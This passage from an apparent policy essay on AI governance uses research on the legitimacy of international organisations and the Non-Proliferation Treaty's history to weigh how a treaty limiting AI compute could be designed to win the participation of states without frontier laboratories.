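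Schoemaker, who directs the Global Digital Governance Lab in Geneva, argues that states without frontier laboratories face a narrower choice than these regional efforts suggest. In July 2026 they had rival American, Chinese and UN plans to consider within a fortnight. Membership of Pax Silica depended on political alignment, and Schoemaker thinks states were in effect being asked to choose a patron. He sees the UN as the only place where states can take part without first picking a bloc. He also recommends that these states pool computing power and purchasing so they have something to bargain with. The African Union's members have begun to try this, but donors and governments have so far paid out far less than they have announced for the $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

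### Does a fair procedure make states comply?

People seem to care how international bodies reach decisions. In an experiment reported in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) varied what about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States learned about the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the International Monetary Fund. Both procedures and results affected how legitimate people thought the bodies were, but fewer features mattered for the Security Council and the climate convention than for the Fund. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Tana Johnson, which found that people see international bodies as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. A council with American and Chinese vetoes would probably also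 seem less legitimate.

People can believe a body is legitimate and still not obey it. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) came closer to measuring compliance by asking 978 officials at international organisations to estimate how well the members of an imaginary organisation would comply. In some versions every member could take part in decisions, and in others a few powerful states dominated. The researchers also varied whether the organisation could impose economic sanctions or only name and shame offenders, whether it could carry out inspections or had to rely on states' own reports, and whether outside experts contributed to its research.

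On a scale from −2 to 2, fair decision-making raised the estimates by about 0.15 and economic sanctions by 0.17. Inspections and outside experts had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Fairness had about as much effect as sanctions, but both effects were small, each moving the average by about 4 per cent of the scale. The four features together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers.

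The survey also measured only what officials expected, and just 8.4 per cent of those invited took part. Officials at security organisations were the most pessimistic, with 45 per cent expecting states to comply barely or not at all. Their pessimism is a concern for AI agreements because governments increasingly treat AI as a security matter.

An organisation can survive a loss of legitimacy. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) uses news coverage to trace public challenges to 32 international organisations over three decades. It finds that only some of them had legitimacy crises, and argues that a crisis can have good effects as well as bad ones.

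A fairer procedure for setting a compute limit would give the United States and China no extra reason to comply, because an unfair one would favour them. It might persuade the states that could host hidden data centres later, as algorithms improve. Fairness would therefore do little to make the limit work in the first few years, but it could become important once twenty or thirty countries were able to break it.

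### Staying in an unequal treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other party promises never to have any. India called this discrimination and never joined. Many states that did join complain that the five have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years and must all agree on the final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The reviews in 2015 and 2022 failed, and the May 2026 review also failed after four weeks. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START, which expired in February, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four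 weeks of negotiations* (2026). Experts cited in that article think the treaty continues with "diminished legitimacy".

Unequal obligations only partly explain the failure. Jiji Press attributes it to differences over disarmament, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. The 2026 dispute was over Iran. The earlier two were over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

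Nearly every state has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the 2026 review conference, only North Korea had announced that it was leaving. Even members that resent the treaty have good reasons to remain, since it restrains their neighbours and makes it easier to buy civilian nuclear technology. Their membership therefore does not show that they think the treaty is fair.

Resentment has made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty harder to strengthen. Brazil announced in 2008 that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not adopted the protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Egypt has refused the same protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty. This kind of refusal would do more damage to an AI treaty. The basic nuclear bargain has hardly changed since 1968, but the parties to a compute limit might have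 to lower it every year, and each time they would need the cooperation of states that disliked the original terms.

### What it costs to include more states

Founders could let any state that meets published criteria join, with an independent panel to judge whether it does. This would not slow the drafting, and it would spare applicants a process like China's entry to the World Trade Organization, which took 15 years because an applicant has to agree its terms with the existing members. But founders could no longer turn away a state they distrusted. If a government passed the necessary laws but seemed unlikely to enforce them, the panel might have to admit it, and the commitments would mean less in practice. Newcomers would also be joining a treaty that others had written.

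The states most exposed to AI accidents could have seats on the body that runs the agreement. The UN's Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate change, already reserves places on its board for small islands and the least developed countries. How much the extra seats would slow changes to the agreement depends mostly on the voting rule. Suppose each member accepts 90 per cent of proposed changes, independently of the others. If the United States and China run the agreement alone and both must agree, 81 per cent of changes pass. If seven exposed states join them and all nine have a veto, the figure falls to 39 per cent. If only the two powers have vetoes and five of the other seven have to agree, it is 79 per cent. Seats without vetoes would therefore slow changes very little, but they would also give the exposed states little power to force through a limit that Washington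 or Beijing opposed.

Sharing benefits costs money and may weaken the agreement's limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, some of which is also useful for building a bomb. Chips pose the same problem, because those that run a hospital's models can also be used in a training run. Members could instead get supervised access to computing power in shared data centres, but poorer states might see that as another form of dependence. Payments can make a state willing to sign without giving anyone the right to rule it. Buchanan and Keohane insist on this difference between serving a state's interests and being legitimate. Still, a government that received something useful would find it easier to defend the agreement at home.

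Review conferences let states that missed the drafting ask for changes later. The nuclear reviews suggest that when every party has to agree, an unrelated regional quarrel can waste the whole meeting. Majority voting would avoid this, but the leading powers might accept only shallow obligations if others could increase them later. A treaty that expires unless its members renew it would give the weaker states more influence. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ran out in 1995, states without nuclear weapons won promises on disarmament and a stronger review process in return for extending it. But because they extended it indefinitely, they could not threaten to withhold renewal when the promises went unfulfilled. An AI treaty that needed renewal every five years would keep that threat available, but it would have the drawback Finke sees in any fixed term.
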